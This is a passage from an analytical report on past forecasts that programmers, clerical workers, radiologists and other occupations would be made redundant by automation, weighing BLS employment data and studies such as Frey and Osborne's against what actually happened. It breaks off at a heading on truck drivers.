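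The shortage helps to explain the predictions. Programmers were expensive, changed jobs often and were reputed to be hard to manage, and by the end of the 1960s labour made up most of the cost of software. Managers therefore wanted tools that would free them from programmers, and vendors readily claimed to have them. Ensmenger and Aspray use this history to answer the sociologist Philip Kraft, who argued in 1977 that management was gradually simplifying programming so that machines, or less skilled people, could do it. They accept that managers tried, but argue that Kraft took the management literature's confident claims at face value when those claims described what managers hoped for.

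The shortage figures also deserve some suspicion. *Enumerating full-time programmers*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, used census and wage data to estimate that there were 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, well below earlier reports. It advised educators to consider whether so many programming courses were justified, although programming employment was still early in a very long expansion.

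One forecast from this period was right. In October 1958 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Automation and employment opportunities for office-workers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a bulletin for young people choosing a career. "Continued expansion in employment of programmers is expected over the long run," Paschell and Willis wrote, because large offices would still need to process huge amounts of data more cheaply. They based this on demand for the work, which people predicting redundancy generally left out. They also expected growing numbers of stenographers and messengers, whose jobs they thought office automation would barely affect. *Automation report from 1958* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) points out that they did not foresee the personal computer or the internet.

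### Herbert Simon's two outcomes

Herbert Simon made the best-known forecast, writing that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful". In March 2025 the AI researcher Andrew Ng disagreed with Simon (quoted in Willison, 2025) and called advice against learning to program some of the worst career advice ever given.

In that sentence, Simon claimed only that the programming occupation was more likely to become extinct than to produce an elite that would run everything. Neither happened, but he could still have been right about which was more likely. His next sentence, "More and more, computers will program themselves", is a plain forecast, and compilers had already begun to make it true.

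Ng cuts some words and does not name the work. The argument resembles that of Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Richard Langlois (2002), examines that essay. In it, Simon predicted that machines able to perform any human function in an organisation were "much less than twenty-five years" away, but no such machines existed by 1985.

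In the same essay, though, Simon wrote that what machines can do "says nothing of how we shall use them". He expected firms to give people the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, he expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By this reasoning, programming jobs would become scarce only if computers improved more at programming than at most other work. Langlois thinks the essay's economics has held up much better than Simon's forecasts about AI.

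Simon was more specific about programming a quarter of a century later, in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent* (1986). He observed that compilers do not deal with a situation that comes "in an unstructured form", so people still had to turn it into something a machine could work on. He thought software engineering would need AI to advance further.

### Application development without programmers

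*Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982), often dated to 1981 in retellings, described new languages in which the user states the desired result and the system works out the steps. In the preface, quoted in Willison's *Application development without programmers*, the computing consultant James Martin argued from a shortage of programmers. Computers had become cheaper than people, and the number of programmers per computer was falling so fast that most machines would "have to work at least in part without programmers". He warned programmers that their jobs would change and that many would resist. He set no date, and although the book's title may suggest layoffs, nothing in those passages implies that the number of programmers would fall.

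Firms were already acting on the same reasoning. *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), published in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, found large and small companies installing systems that let ordinary employees write their own queries and reports, because there were not enough analysts and programmers to do it for them. The following month EDP Analyzer (1981) described IBM Canada's "information centre", where eleven analysts supported more than 800 such users, who accounted for a quarter of the company's computer use. The ratio of more than seventy users to one analyst overstates the labour saved, because some of those reports would never have existed if a programmer had had to write them.

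Many of these tools, which the industry called fourth-generation languages, are still in use, including report builders and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The Last One, released by a small British company in 1981, left much less behind. It asked the user to choose from menus and then wrote a program in BASIC. Its name was a sales pitch that explicitly predicted programmers would become redundant. Its creator said it meant "the last human-produced program that needs to be written".

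Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools let designers draw a system as diagrams and generate some of the code from them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts CASE among earlier attempts to automate software production, and notes that computing occupations generally kept growing strongly despite such tools.

Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a budget of about ¥57 billion (roughly $320 million) over ten years, to build computers that could reason in logic and understand something close to ordinary language. Logic languages such as Prolog let a person state how the output should relate to the input and leave the machine to work out how to produce it. This implied that programmers might become redundant, though the project had other goals. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Prolog could not represent most real problems, its interpreters struggled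 with many of those it could, and by the end of the decade most programmers were working in C and similar languages. Researchers who had hoped to replace programmers settled for assisting them. A group at MIT had chosen that aim in the 1970s with its Programmer's Apprentice, which was meant to handle the details while a person made the larger decisions and checked the results.

Headlines went further than the people they quoted, as they do now. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* describes a September 1987 article in the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* whose Hebrew headline called programming "a profession with no future". Ezra Ben-Kochav, the specialist in the article, made the narrower claim that programming was a shrinking part of building a system, because the new tools needed less expertise and halved development time. He may well have been right about that. He also said that American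 students were turning away from computer science because demand for graduates was falling. But by 2000 the United States had about 700,000 full-time programmers, plus a similar number of software developers. The number of programmers was roughly four times the 1973 estimate, though the two counts used different methods.

### Reuse, offshoring and low-code

In the 1990s the hope was that engineers would assemble programs from existing parts. Government agencies set up libraries of free software components, but Mohammadi and colleagues write that "there were no takers". A stored component rarely did exactly what a new program needed, and programmers distrusted code they had not written. Reuse eventually worked inside companies that built many similar products and planned the shared parts in advance. It changed how their engineers worked, but the companies still needed them.

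In the early 2000s, firms were moving coding to countries with lower wages, above all India. In October 2004, Max Goff's *The Extinction of the Programming Species* referred to "recent chatter" about the end of the US programmer. Goff predicted that programmers everywhere would become as extinct as blacksmiths "in relatively short order", but because work itself was evolving, not because of offshoring. More than twenty years later, there are still well over a million and a half software developers in the United States alone.

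Warnings about offshoring proved more accurate than Goff's prediction. US programmer employment fell by 30 percent between 1999 and 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When the agency projected a further decline after 2019, its researchers attributed it mostly to offshoring. They said the role of offshoring makes it hard to blame automation for the earlier losses. Writing code from an existing design is easier to send abroad than deciding what to build, so developers held a larger share of the American jobs that remained.

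Low-code tools, which spread in the 2010s, let people build business applications by arranging ready-made parts on a screen. They revived Martin's idea and his reasoning. A 2015 article featured in Slashdot's *The Robots That Will Put Coders Out of Work* argued that the answer to a shortage of coders was to work out "how not to need those hard-to-find human experts", and that this was already happening in some areas. The article gave no clear timeline, but developers were still needed in 2019, when the US had about 1.7 million of them.

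### The long-run numbers, and how much is relabelling

A popular account of US programmer employment shows a fall from 700,000 in 2000 to 425,000 in 2019 and 121,000 in 2024. Each number is genuine, but the last comes from a different source. The first two come from a household survey and cover full-time employees. The third comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections data, which are based mainly on an employer survey and include the self-employed.

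| Year | Programmers (household survey) | Developers (household survey) | Programmers (projections data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 | – |
| 2008 | – | – | 426,700 |
| 2018 | – | – | 250,300 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,710,000 | 213,900 |
| 2024 | – | – | 121,200 |

For 2019, the household count is twice the other one, although it leaves out the self-employed. The likeliest reason is that people describe their own jobs to the household survey, and many who call themselves programmers have employers who class them as developers. Anyone who joins the two series therefore turns a difference of definition into a loss of jobs. Within a single series the decline is still steep, at 39 percent from 2000 to 2019 among households and 72 percent from 2008 to 2024 in the projections data. (The same projections data show about 1.7 million developers in 2024. That is no evidence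 of a standstill since 2019, because the earlier figure comes from households.)

Relabelling programmers as developers cannot explain the growth in the combined total of the two, which rose from about 1.4 million in 2000 to a little over 2.1 million in 2019, an increase of just over 50 percent. All US jobs grew by about 17 percent between 1999 and 2018. If every one of the 275,000 programmer jobs that vanished had become a developer job, that would account for about 27 percent of the growth in developers. Some of the remaining 735,000 may have been relabelled from neighbouring occupations such as systems analyst, which these figures cannot rule out, but that is unlikely to account for all of them.

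Relabelling can also occur when a person stays with the same employer but does less coding and more design. Something similar happened to the ENIAC coders and, according to Ensmenger, to the programmers who learned COBOL. Official statistics count this as one job lost and one gained, although the same person is still employed, with different duties that they may or may not welcome.

### When the official forecast was too optimistic

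The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the opposite mistake and underestimated job losses. For 2008 to 2018, it projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 2.9 percent, a loss of about 12,000 jobs. The number fell by 41.3 percent, from 426,700 to 250,300, a loss of 176,400. The agency published this comparison in a later study of automation forecasts. At a constant annual rate of decline, about 23 percent of the jobs would have disappeared within five years, enough to count as a severe near-term loss. A change in the official classification in 2010 may account for part of the decline.

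The next projection also appears to have underestimated the decline. The agency expected the number of programmers to fall by 9.4 percent between 2019 and 2029, to 193,800, and warned that the drop might be larger. By 2024 there were 121,200, already 37 percent below the figure projected for 2029, though AI may have contributed to the last part of that decline.

A prediction in 2008 that two in five computer programming jobs would disappear within ten years would have sounded alarmist, but it would have been right. Avoiding a software career because of it would still have been a bad mistake. The field has therefore already had near-term losses on the scale that people now fear for software engineers, in the narrower of its two occupations and without generative AI. The agency's current projection for developers is a useful baseline, but it could therefore miss by a wide margin in either direction.

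### How much weight the precedents can bear

Forecasts that programmers would become redundant failed for two reasons. The Last One, the Fifth Generation and the component libraries did not do what their promoters said. We can learn from them about overconfident technologists, but not about what happens to jobs when a tool works. Compilers and fourth-generation languages did work, and employment grew after both because the tools left much of the job to people and demand for software kept rising. Offshoring also worked, and the narrow occupation of programmer shrank badly. Only compilers, fourth-generation languages and offshoring are relevant to today's question, because AI can write code.

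The six predictions are also not independent of one another. All of them fall within one long expansion of computing, mostly in one country, and the tools that worked kept automating the same part of the job, translating a design into instructions. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence that such predictions always fail than six independent failures would be. Even six independent failures would be limited evidence, because if each prediction had had a one-in-five chance of coming true, all six would still have failed about a quarter of the time.

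The record is also selective. People who list old predictions about programmers usually want to show that the new ones are wrong, so they collect the failures. Their lists seldom include Paschell and Willis's correct forecast or the decline in computer programmer jobs that critics of offshoring predicted. No one has assembled a full set of forecasts about programmers, recorded at the time and scored afterwards, that would show how often they fail. The cases do support the more modest conclusion that automating the writing of code has so far not been enough to reduce the number of people who make software. A tool that also takes over the analysis, the half of the work that Ware thought no programming language could shorten, would be different from these earlier cases.

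## How automation forecasts covering the whole economy turned out

Forecasts that cover the whole economy are easier to judge than the scattered predictions about programmers, because their makers rated hundreds of occupations by a single method and published the ratings in advance. Neither critics nor defenders can then pick out only the cases that support their view.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

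In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Other researchers soon applied their ratings to countries from Finland to South Africa. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, reached the figure in four stages:

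1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they took 70 occupations and gave each a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, or a 0 if not. They worked from the job descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and chose the occupations they felt surest about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants got a 1. Dentists, lawyers and preschool teachers got a 0.
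2. From the same database they took nine ratings of what each occupation demands, all of them things that were hard to automate in 2013. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped or awkward positions), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others).
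3. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the label from the nine ratings, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1.
4. They classed every occupation at 0.7 or above as high risk and added up the people who worked in those occupations in 2010. The total came to 47 percent of employment, with another 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk, below 0.3.

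The model combines the nine ratings into a single score, f, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero gives 50 percent. Frey and Osborne chose a version in which f can vary nonlinearly with the ratings, instead of adding them up with fixed weights. They tested it by fitting it to half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different halves. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but not that they are right. If the group had mislabelled accountants, the model would have learned the mistake and applied it to similar occupations.

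The ratings put software engineers among the safer workers. Application developers were given about a 4 percent probability of automation, and computer programmers were given 48 percent, in the middle of the medium band.

### What they claimed, then and later

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of what technology could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but many readers took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear by about 2030. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the extra work people take on when a machine frees up their time. Readers had some reason to see a forecast, though, because Frey and Osborne also treated the probabilities as a rough timeline and wrote that the highest-rated occupations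 were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

After ChatGPT appeared, Frey and Osborne (2023) revisited their 2013 work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They conceded that algorithms could now do jobs and tasks well beyond what they had expected, including many that involve dealing with people through a screen. They still expected the three kinds of difficulty they had originally identified to limit automation for the foreseeable future, barring a major breakthrough. Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, reported that Frey and Osborne declined to give a new headline figure.

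Their new forecast was more about pay than jobs. They compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which let drivers who had never memorised a city's streets compete with those who had. When Uber entered a city, existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall. They expected AI to help novices in the same way, so that writers, designers and coders would face more competition, but they wrote that Copilot would not replace coders.

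The second Oxford paper underestimated the technology. It suggested that language models might already be close to their upper limit in 2023, because developers were running out of text to train on. The coding agents of 2026 are far more capable than the models of 2023. A reader who relied on both papers would have worried too much about jobs and then too little about AI's capabilities.

### Whether the ratings predicted job growth

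In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, tested the ratings against US employment from 2013 to 2018. They asked only whether occupations with high ratings had done worse than those with low ones, not whether 47 percent of jobs had gone, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment. Their data covered all 702 occupations except hunters and trappers, and they gave larger occupations more weight.

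High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent over the five years, and all the others by about 10.9 percent. If the ratings were unrelated to job growth, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The full probability ratings predicted growth better than the high-risk label. Occupations rated 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than those rated 0, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

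Coelli and Borland then added an older classification, used by economists since 2003, which sorts jobs by whether the work is routine (follows set procedures) and whether it is manual or mental. Routine mental work, mostly office and sales jobs, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. After they allowed for this, the effect of Frey and Osborne's rating shrank to 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two measures overlap heavily, since 81 percent of employment in routine mental jobs was already in the high-risk class. The ratings contained some information about which jobs would do badly, but economists could already get most of it from the older classification.

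Five years is a short time to test a claim about a decade or two, but if the high-risk jobs had disappeared at an even pace over twenty years, about a quarter of them would have been gone by 2018. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, instead nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

### Why 47 percent was probably too high

Coelli and Borland trace the upward bias mainly to the 70 hand labels. The group rated accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official task list for that occupation includes interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems. The question the group answered also assumed that "big data" would be available. But somebody has to collect that data, and 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations labeled automatable involve at least an average amount of information gathering. Coelli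 and Borland also suspect that technologists overrate their own technology, much as surgeons have overrated their own operations.

The physical ratings also point to a fault in the labels. Frey and Osborne argued that robots would struggle with work that needs skilled hands, yet occupations with high dexterity ratings came out riskier rather than safer. When Coelli and Borland used two simpler models instead, the high-risk share rose to 54 or 55 percent, so the original model's complexity had not pushed the number up.

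The headline also depends on where the authors drew the line. Using Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with other cut-offs. (Their count leaves out self-employed people, which is why it gives 48 percent at 0.7 instead of 47.)

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
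| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

No theory favours a threshold of 0.7 over 0.8 or 0.9. The method also counts every job in an occupation above the threshold and none below it. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead assessed the risk for individual workers from what they reported doing at work, and estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland attribute most of the difference between the two estimates to the coarse data behind the 9 percent figure, which sorted workers into only 39 occupational groups and so blurred the contrast between risky and safe occupations. The range of plausible estimates was therefore very wide.

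### The jobs that automation writers said would go

In 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked up what had happened to the occupations that four widely cited works on automation used as examples of jobs robots and AI were about to take. He could follow 27 of these occupations in the official figures, and together they accounted for about a fifth of all US jobs. The writers had picked the examples themselves, so the results should have favoured their argument.

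Total employment in the 27 occupations thought to be at risk from automation grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent growth in all US jobs. The BLS had projected 7.8 percent for the group.

| Change in employment, 2008–18 | Projected in advance | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |
| All occupations on Handel's list | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| Those exposed mainly to new robots and AI | +8.7% | +13.9% |
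| Those that older computing had also affected | +7.1% | +2.7% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that fast food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by 2030 or so. By 2018 employment had grown by almost a million jobs.

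The close match between 7.5 and 7.8 percent makes the official forecasts look more accurate than they were, because large errors on single occupations cancelled out. The BLS was too optimistic about 12 of the 16 occupations it could compare among those that older computing had already affected, including computer programmers, whose numbers fell 41 percent. Most of the shortfall came from the recession that began in December 2007, which held back jobs of every kind, but a forecaster can't tell in advance which occupation will turn out like the telemarketers.

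Frey and Osborne's forecast for telemarketers was right, but mostly for the wrong reason. They gave the occupation a 99 percent probability of automation, and half the jobs later disappeared. BLS researchers attributed most of that fall to do-not-call registers and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls.

### How often an occupation shrinks that fast

An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades, close to the loss people read into Frey and Osborne's figure. Handel checked how common such declines had been among the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018. About 15 percent of them, which held 9 percent of the jobs in 1999, shrank by 25 percent or more per decade.

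Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, 13 percent of jobs were in occupations shrinking that fast, compared with about 5 percent among those with more than 250,000, the group that includes software developers. Fifty-five occupations grew by half or more per decade, while 21 shrank by half or more. These figures include losses from every cause, including trade and offshoring, and cover occupations whether or not a machine could do the work. They are therefore only a starting point for estimating the risk to software engineers.

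Some occupations declined severely, but their combined losses were smaller than the automation literature implied. About 80 occupations lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the 19 years. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all US jobs in 1999. That is less than a tenth of a 47 percent loss. Other occupations added far more jobs than these lost.

Older technology caused most of the largest losses. Employment fell 80 percent among word processors and typists and 66 percent among data entry keyers. Handel attributes both declines to the continuing effects of the personal computer, which had spread through offices since the early 1980s, and argues that a technology's immediate effects tend to be smaller than people expect, while its full effects take decades.

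### Two forecasts with a due date

In 1984, Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, and Faye Duchin tried to calculate how computers would affect US employment by 2000. They used an *input-output model*, a table of what each industry buys from every other industry and how many workers of each kind it needs per unit of output. They changed the entries to allow for robots, computers and office machines, then worked out how many people the economy would need to produce a given quantity of goods and services, including the extra workers who would make the computers.

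Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin estimated that automation would save about a tenth of the labour that the old methods would have needed. According to the publisher's summary of the 1986 book version (carried by the bookseller Schweitzer Online), automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the change smoothly. The unemployment forecast held up, since the US rate in 2000 was 4 percent, the lowest in three decades. Nobody can check the estimated labour saving directly, because it compares the real economy with one that never adopted the machines.

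Leontief and Duchin did less well on office workers, whose decline they expected too early. They forecast that clerical workers would fall from about 18 percent of all workers in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 14 percent, on a slightly different definition, and the number of clerical workers had risen. Sceptics in the 1980s had objected that such forecasts relied on exaggerated claims for office machines, and their view held up for the rest of the century. But 12 of the 30 occupations on Handel's list of the biggest losers between 1999 and 2018 are office and clerical jobs.

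In June 2016, the market research firm Forrester forecast that robots, AI and other automation would replace 16 percent of US jobs by 2025 and create new jobs equal to 9 percent, for a net loss of 7 percent. Another Forrester report that year forecast a net loss of 6 percent by 2021. Instead, the number of people on US payrolls grew from about 144 million in mid-2016 to more than 150 million in February 2020, before the pandemic disrupted the economy, and to about 159 million in 2025.

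It is hard to believe that automation held employment down by as much as Forrester forecast. Seven percent of jobs in 2016 was about 10 million, but only about 7 million Americans were unemployed in 2025, so hiring all of them would not have filled that many jobs. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work was also already near its highest in two decades. Automation probably did remove many jobs over those nine years, but most people who lost them found others. In 2023 Forrester made a more cautious forecast, that generative AI would replace 2.4 million US jobs by 2030, about 1.5 percent of the total.

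### The ratings after ChatGPT

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July 2026, tested two sets of occupation scores against employment in 2019 and 2024, the latter early in the period of generative AI. The first set was Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The second came from Microsoft researchers, who used 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to estimate which occupations' tasks AI could help with or do. The Microsoft researchers had published the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and the Chicago paper could match 70 of these to Frey and Osborne's list.

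| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–24 | How the figure was calculated |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (Frey and Osborne) | −3% | Average of 36 occupations |
| Moderate risk | −6% | Average of 18 occupations |
| Low risk | +8% | Average of 16 occupations |
| Highest Copilot scores | +4% | Total jobs in the group |
| Lowest Copilot scores | −1% | Total jobs in the group |

The old ratings separated low-risk occupations from the rest, which is more than Coelli and Borland might have expected. But the average for each risk group counts every occupation equally, regardless of size, so a few unusual cases have a large effect. Employment of fashion models, for example, rose 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk average drops from −3 to about −6 percent, level with the moderate-risk group. Frey and Osborne cited fashion modelling in 2023 as an early success of their method because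 companies had begun to generate digital models.

By 2024, employment in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores had grown by 4 percent, slightly less than US employment as a whole, which grew by about 5 percent. Employment in these occupations fell from 8.66 to 8.62 million between 2023 and 2024, but a one-year fall of half a percent is too small to interpret. Broady and her co-authors conclude that exposure "does not map mechanically onto job loss", at least in the short run, and they do not claim to have shown what caused any of the changes. The 70 matched occupations include neither software developers nor computer programmers, so the paper provides only indirect evidence about software engineering jobs.

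In 2013 Frey and Osborne called forklifts "imminently automatable", and in 2023 they still expected forklift driving to be automated. Employment of forklift operators, counted together with drivers of other industrial trucks, rose 28 percent between 2019 and 2024. In 2023 they also expected copy editing to be automated. Employment of proofreaders and copy markers fell by a third.

### Were these ever forecasts?

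Defenders of exposure studies can say that the studies never predicted job losses, so employment figures can't refute them. This is true of Frey and Osborne's formal claim. They even wrote that nobody could judge whether an occupation was truly computerisable until someone had computerised it, "at some indeterminate point in the future", so the claim can't be proved wrong by any particular date.

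This objection doesn't undermine Coelli and Borland's test, because the test sets a low bar for the ratings. From 2013 to 2018, growth differed by about 6.6 percentage points between jobs at the very bottom of the scale and jobs at the very top. That is useful to someone choosing a career, but it is much smaller than the difference between a job that exists and one that doesn't. Handel's study is weaker as a criticism of Frey and Osborne, since he treats their 47 percent as a forecast of job losses. It is an entirely fair criticism of the writers who said hamburger cooks and truck drivers would be the next to lose their jobs, and of Forrester, which gave a number and a year.

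Exposure scores can also be too low. Frey and Osborne point out that lamplighters were replaced without anyone building a robot to carry a ladder and climb lamp posts. Electric street lamps with their own switches first made the job so easy that children could do it. Engineers then controlled the lamps from substations and needed hardly any lamplighters. A task-by-task score would have rated the job safe. Software engineers face a similar risk if firms reorganise the work around AI instead of handing over existing tasks one at a time.

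### Evidence from before language models

Most of the evidence in these studies ends in 2018 or 2019, when no AI could write a working program from a description in plain English. People who think language models are a different kind of technology can fairly object that the studies didn't test them. The studies measure how accurately people forecast the effects of earlier machines and how quickly those machines' abilities led to job losses, but they can't show how many jobs today's AI will eliminate.

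The Chicago figures extend further, but only to 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The survey behind them pools responses from three years, so the 2024 figures include answers from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They would therefore show only a small part of any sudden fall in 2024.

Two occupations on Handel's list went from growth to decline. Employment of interpreters and translators grew by almost half between 2008 and 2018, then fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2024. Employment of customer service representatives grew by a third, then fell by 7 percent. Both jobs consist largely of handling language, so one would expect language models to affect them early. But AI is only one possible cause, because the figures for the two periods come from different official series, the pandemic intervened, and translation software was improving long before ChatGPT. Other occupations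 on the list went from decline to growth. Employment of ticket agents fell by a fifth in the earlier period, then rose by 3 percent.

Frey and Osborne also believed they were seeing a break with the past. They argued in 2013 that historical data could not show the effect of technology that firms had barely begun to use. Most of the years they were worried about have since passed without the losses their readers expected, which is a reason to ask for evidence when someone says that the past no longer applies. This outcome is weaker evidence about language models, which already do much of the creative and conversational work that Frey and Osborne thought would stay out of reach for decades.

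## Radiologists, drafters, bank tellers and others: forecasts for single occupations

Averages over hundreds of occupations show how often forecasters were wrong but not why, so this section looks at seven single occupations. The United States gained radiologists and truck drivers after people predicted that those jobs would disappear, and it lost most of its telemarketers. Employment of drafters, bank tellers, telephone operators and translators held up for years after the machines arrived, then fell. The seven cases were hand-picked, so they can't supply a base rate, but they can show forecasters what to look for.

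### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that he found the argument compelling and that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

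Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. The prediction lay within Hinton's own field, and part of it came true quickly. In 2017 the model CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN report.

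Most of these products do one task on one kind of image. Deena Mousa explains in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that one model might look for nodules in a chest scan and another for broken ribs, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans at American hospitals. A model's performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from outside the hospital where it was trained.

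The FDA approved software for spotting breast cancer in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that the seven clinics using the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, stopped paying extra for it in 2018. Forecasts based on the trials would have greatly overestimated how much the software would help in clinics.

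Hinton's advice about training turned out badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the following decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Training takes five or six years, so a student who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 would have qualified as the shortage grew. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

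Pay is a better measure of demand for radiologists than headcount, because the number of training places limits how many radiologists there can be. If hospitals had wanted fewer, pay would probably have fallen before headcount did. Instead, average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, when hospitals also offered a record 1,208 training positions.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The rest went to supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. On those figures, software that made interpretation instantaneous would let a radiologist do about 1.6 times as much work. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the other 64 percent includes meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures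 that many radiologists don't do. A typical radiologist probably spends more than 36 percent of their time interpreting images, which would make the possible gain larger.

The other reason is that doctors order more scans when scans get quicker. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. It laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Works in Progress treats this as a case of elastic demand, with doctors ordering more scans as waits got shorter. The typical wait for a report on an emergency X-ray fell from 76 hours before hospitals digitised to 38 hours afterwards. An ageing population has added to demand since then, so faster reading doesn't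 explain all of the growth.

### How far the law explains it

Radiologists also have legal protection that most workers lack. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician reviewed, because a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

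Ben_West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, concludes that the survival of radiologists' jobs is weak evidence about other occupations. He checked a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found that patients could not legally use any of them on their own. Only one had a billing code, and a provider could charge for it only in combination with human work.

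Programmers have almost none of this protection. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and no insurer withholds payment because a machine wrote the code. Some software, such as that in aircraft or medical devices, has to pass regulatory checks, but most doesn't. An employer who decides that a coding agent is good enough can act on that decision the same week. Radiology is therefore a less reassuring precedent for software engineers, because part of what protected radiologists was the law.

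The law is only part of the explanation, though. A commenter on Ben_West's post noted that regulators may forbid some uses partly because the tools don't work well enough yet. A rule that a doctor must sign each report can keep radiologists employed, but it doesn't explain why hospitals order so many more reports. The other two explanations, that reading scans is part of a larger job and that cheaper scans create demand, could also apply to software.

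New York may soon test how much the law protects radiologists' jobs. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospital system, the country's largest, told a business forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the system were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that radiologists have become expensive as demand for imaging has grown. Their high pay is the best evidence against Hinton's forecast, but it also gives hospitals a reason to replace them later than he predicted. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) treats the plan as possible soon, though Katz still needs the rules to change.

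### Truck drivers

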